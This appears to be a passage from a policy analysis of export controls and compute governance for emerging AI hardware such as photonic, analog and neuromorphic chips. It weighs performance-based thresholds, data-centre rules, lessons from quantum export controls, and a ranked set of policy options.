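The committee also asked Commerce to consider naming silicon photonics in the control list, because it thought existing entries probably did not cover photonic and hybrid chips. An older entry does cover optical computers, although its definition may exclude today's photonic processors. Naming silicon photonics would close that gap, but it could also restrict optical links that do no computing, and it would not cover analog memory chips.

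A threshold for delivered performance would apply to any technology. Regulators could publish a few standard AI models, state how accurate the results must be, and measure how many tokens a second a complete system generates. They could then rate an analog chip by its output, without deciding how many bits its arithmetic had. Asia Society discusses a performance-based sliding scale for chip exports. Lindsay Rand's *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* (2023) recommends clear definitions, performance measures and test procedures for new computing hardware and software in military use.

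Testing is harder than applying the present formula because it requires a working system and software that can run the standard model, while the formula needs only the figures on a data sheet. A developer could supply slow software to stay below the limit, or design a chip that does badly on the published models and well on others. Rand warns that good measures are often hard to find for new technologies, and a circuit that only generates random samples might not run a language model at all. Regulators could therefore keep the formula for digital chips and use the test only where the formula gives no clear answer.

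### Whether present rules miss neuromorphic chips

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that current AI rules do not fit neuromorphic hardware, and that export controls based on computing thresholds "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips". They reason that spiking circuits work only when a signal arrives, so the number of arithmetic operations is a poor measure of what they can do.

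Kashif and colleagues' main example is IBM's NorthPole, a processor that keeps its memory beside its arithmetic circuits. A machine with 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second. They report that it was about 73 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia H100.

This example only weakly supports their claim, because NorthPole is a digital chip and the model was an ordinary transformer with 4-bit numbers. Such a model needs about two operations per weight for each token, so the machine performed about 170 trillion operations a second. The same model requires about the same number of multiplications on any chip, which contradicts Kashif and colleagues' suggestion that NorthPole needed roughly a hundredth as many operations as an H100. IBM lists each card's peak as about 400 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a total processing performance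 (TPP) of 1,600. The TPP formula works for NorthPole, which falls below the main export threshold of 4,800 because it is less powerful than an H100. The efficiency comparison is also uneven, since NorthPole handled 28 requests at a time and the H100 handled one.

The legal argument has gaps too. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to training a model, whereas neuromorphic chips are mainly useful for running one. The EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system does, so they would apply to a medical device with a neuromorphic chip. Kashif and colleagues also cite the American AI Diffusion Rule as a computing threshold, but the Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

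Kashif and colleagues are more convincing about chips that keep learning after sale, because an auditor may approve weights that soon change. They propose publishing a *weight-change ratio*, the share of connections that changed during a period. If a chip with a million connections usually changes 200 of them between checks and then changes 50,000, the ratio jumps from 0.02% to 5%, which would alert an inspector. However, ordinary digital computers can also keep training a model, and the EU's AI Act already has provisions for systems that continue to learn.

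Energy per inference, another proposed measure, would make a poor control threshold. Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, and a GPU uses at least 4,000 times as much, but this efficiency doesn't indicate whether Loihi 2 could run a dangerous model. The gap in export rules is in their coverage of analog neuromorphic chips, which have no fixed bit length. A test of delivered performance could close it.

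### Rules for data centres, cloud services and developers

Rules that apply to whoever trains or runs a large model can work for any kind of chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could already require licences for training runs above a computing threshold if they relied on reports from developers. Chatham House recommends combining training thresholds with identity checks on cloud customers and limits on who can run advanced models, and at what scale. A rival would find it harder to get around all of these at once. Sastry and colleagues calculated that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million at early 2024 prices, so identity checks at that level would affect very few cloud customers.

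The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that the US Congress was increasingly interested in restricting remote access to advanced computing, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews several bills, including a Remote Access Security Act. The government's remote-access rule of November 2026 still counts only hardware that meets the limits for digital chips. Officials could make it a much better hedge by also counting any other hardware that delivers the same performance.

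Rules for data centres would fail if developers could train leading models on scattered home computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers such training unlikely ever to be feasible. It also argues that better algorithms need not make computing thresholds obsolete. Developers with more computing power will probably stay ahead, so regulators can keep raising the threshold to follow the most capable models.

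New hardware could still make these rules harder to enforce. If a complete system used a fifth of the energy, a 100-megawatt data centre would need only 20 megawatts and be easier to hide. Jurisdiction is a more basic limit, because an American rule cannot govern a Chinese developer that uses Chinese chips in China. Rules for data centres and developers can therefore replace fab-centred controls for supervising AI at home and in allied countries, but not for denying computing power to a rival. Sastry and colleagues also warn that central control over computing creates privacy risks and opportunities to abuse power.

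### The case against early controls

Quantum computing is the closest precedent for controlling hardware before it has much of a market. In 2022, Parker and colleagues advised against export controls on quantum computers. They argued that progress depended on open international research, that start-ups might not survive on domestic sales alone, and that nobody could yet tell which devices would matter for defence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also warned in 2023 that premature controls could slow innovation and handicap American companies.

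The United States introduced export controls on quantum computers in September 2024. *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024) reports that officials exempted most foreign employees working with the technology in America from licence requirements, because they feared severe harm to research. Companies had to keep records instead, but even that burdened start-ups without their own lawyers.

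Gaps between countries' quantum export controls made them less effective at first. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), reporting on an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes how Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence to export dilution refrigerators, which cool many quantum computers, to a Beijing laboratory. The laboratory reportedly bought refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors instead, before Finland's controls took full effect. Within two years of the first controls, Chinese organisations were producing their own refrigerators in factories.

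RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* explains why substitutes appeared so quickly. Chinese laboratories had preferred established foreign suppliers, but the controls forced them to work with local ones and help them improve. The quantum supply chain is also much shallower than the one for advanced chips. But China had been supporting local suppliers for years and had expected controls since 2018, so some of these products would probably have appeared anyway. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that more controls on computing would give rivals another reason to build an alternative system.

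The argument against early controls is even stronger for alternative AI hardware, whose makers have few customers and whose best designs are still unknown. *Emerging Computing Paradigms and Future Security Threats* (Dable-Heath, 2024) concludes that attacks using most new kinds of computer, apart from quantum ones, are not a pressing concern. That conclusion is about security attacks rather than the supply of AI computation, but it removes one possible reason for imposing controls early.

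### Allied agreements and research funding

Allied agreements work best where a few companies make something essential. Many companies make lasers and photonic components, so controls on them mostly add cost and delay, according to The Quantum Insider. Superconducting logic needs specialised cooling, but China also has that technology and restricts its own exports of equipment for temperatures below 6 kelvin.

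Allies could begin by sharing sales reports and agreeing on definitions, so that they can act together if a challenger begins to succeed. They need not wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has obstructed updates since 2022, because they have already coordinated national rules on quantum technology outside it. CNAS's *Quantum Computing's Industrial Challenge* (2026) warns that the United States and Europe could otherwise develop costly, fragmented industries as each tries to become self-reliant.

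Research funding might keep part of a successful challenger's supply chain within reach of controls, and it would train people who could assess foreign hardware. Parker and colleagues recommended broad government support for quantum research, on which the United States was spending $710 million a year in 2021. In May 2026 the US government proposed investing $2 billion in nine quantum companies. CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026) identifies gaps in American manufacturing and a reliance on suppliers in China and elsewhere.

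The same funding could also make the hardware shift more likely, because research results spread between countries. If the $2 billion fund raised the chance of escape from 1% to 1.2%, its expected benefit would fall from $500 million to $400 million.

### Ranking the options

The ranking is for a government that accepts the central forecast and values the loss at about $100 billion. The costs are rough judgements.

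| Rank | Option | Added cost | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring and yearly review | About $5 million a year | Too little information, or no action on the findings |
| 2 | Rules for data centres, cloud services and developers that cover any hardware | Little, where such rules already exist | No authority over a rival's data centres |
| 3 | Tests of delivered performance | About $10 million a year for a laboratory | Developers manipulate the results |
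| 4 | Allied agreements on specialised factories | Staff time at first, lost sales later | Suppliers outside the alliance |
| 5 | Research funding | $2 billion or more | Faster progress helps rivals too |
| 6 | Export controls on challengers now | Lost sales and slower research | Rivals build their own supply chains |

Monitoring comes first because it is worth funding even if the sceptic's forecast is right, and it helps governments decide when to take the other measures. Extending existing data-centre rules to all hardware would also add little expense. A 1% risk of a hardware shift would not justify creating such rules, but smuggling and China's own digital chips already give governments reasons to have them.

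A permanent test laboratory would cost $140 million by 2040. If it prevented another 10% of the loss, its expected benefit would be $100 million, which is less than its cost. Regulators could design the test now and build the laboratory once a challenger was shipping thousands of systems.

If a Chinese cloud company started serving a leading model on hardware made only in Chinese factories, research funding and allied agreements would become the top priorities. Research funding would also become a higher priority if the government estimated the loss at well above $400 billion.

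Ordinary digital chips could change the order of priorities sooner than photonic or analog hardware. If Huawei's processors had already halved the value of fab-centered controls, those controls could prevent only $50 billion in losses. The review team's expected benefit would fall to $125 million, which is still more than its cost. However, rules for data centres and developers would become the first priority because they would be needed whether or not photonic or analog hardware succeeded.
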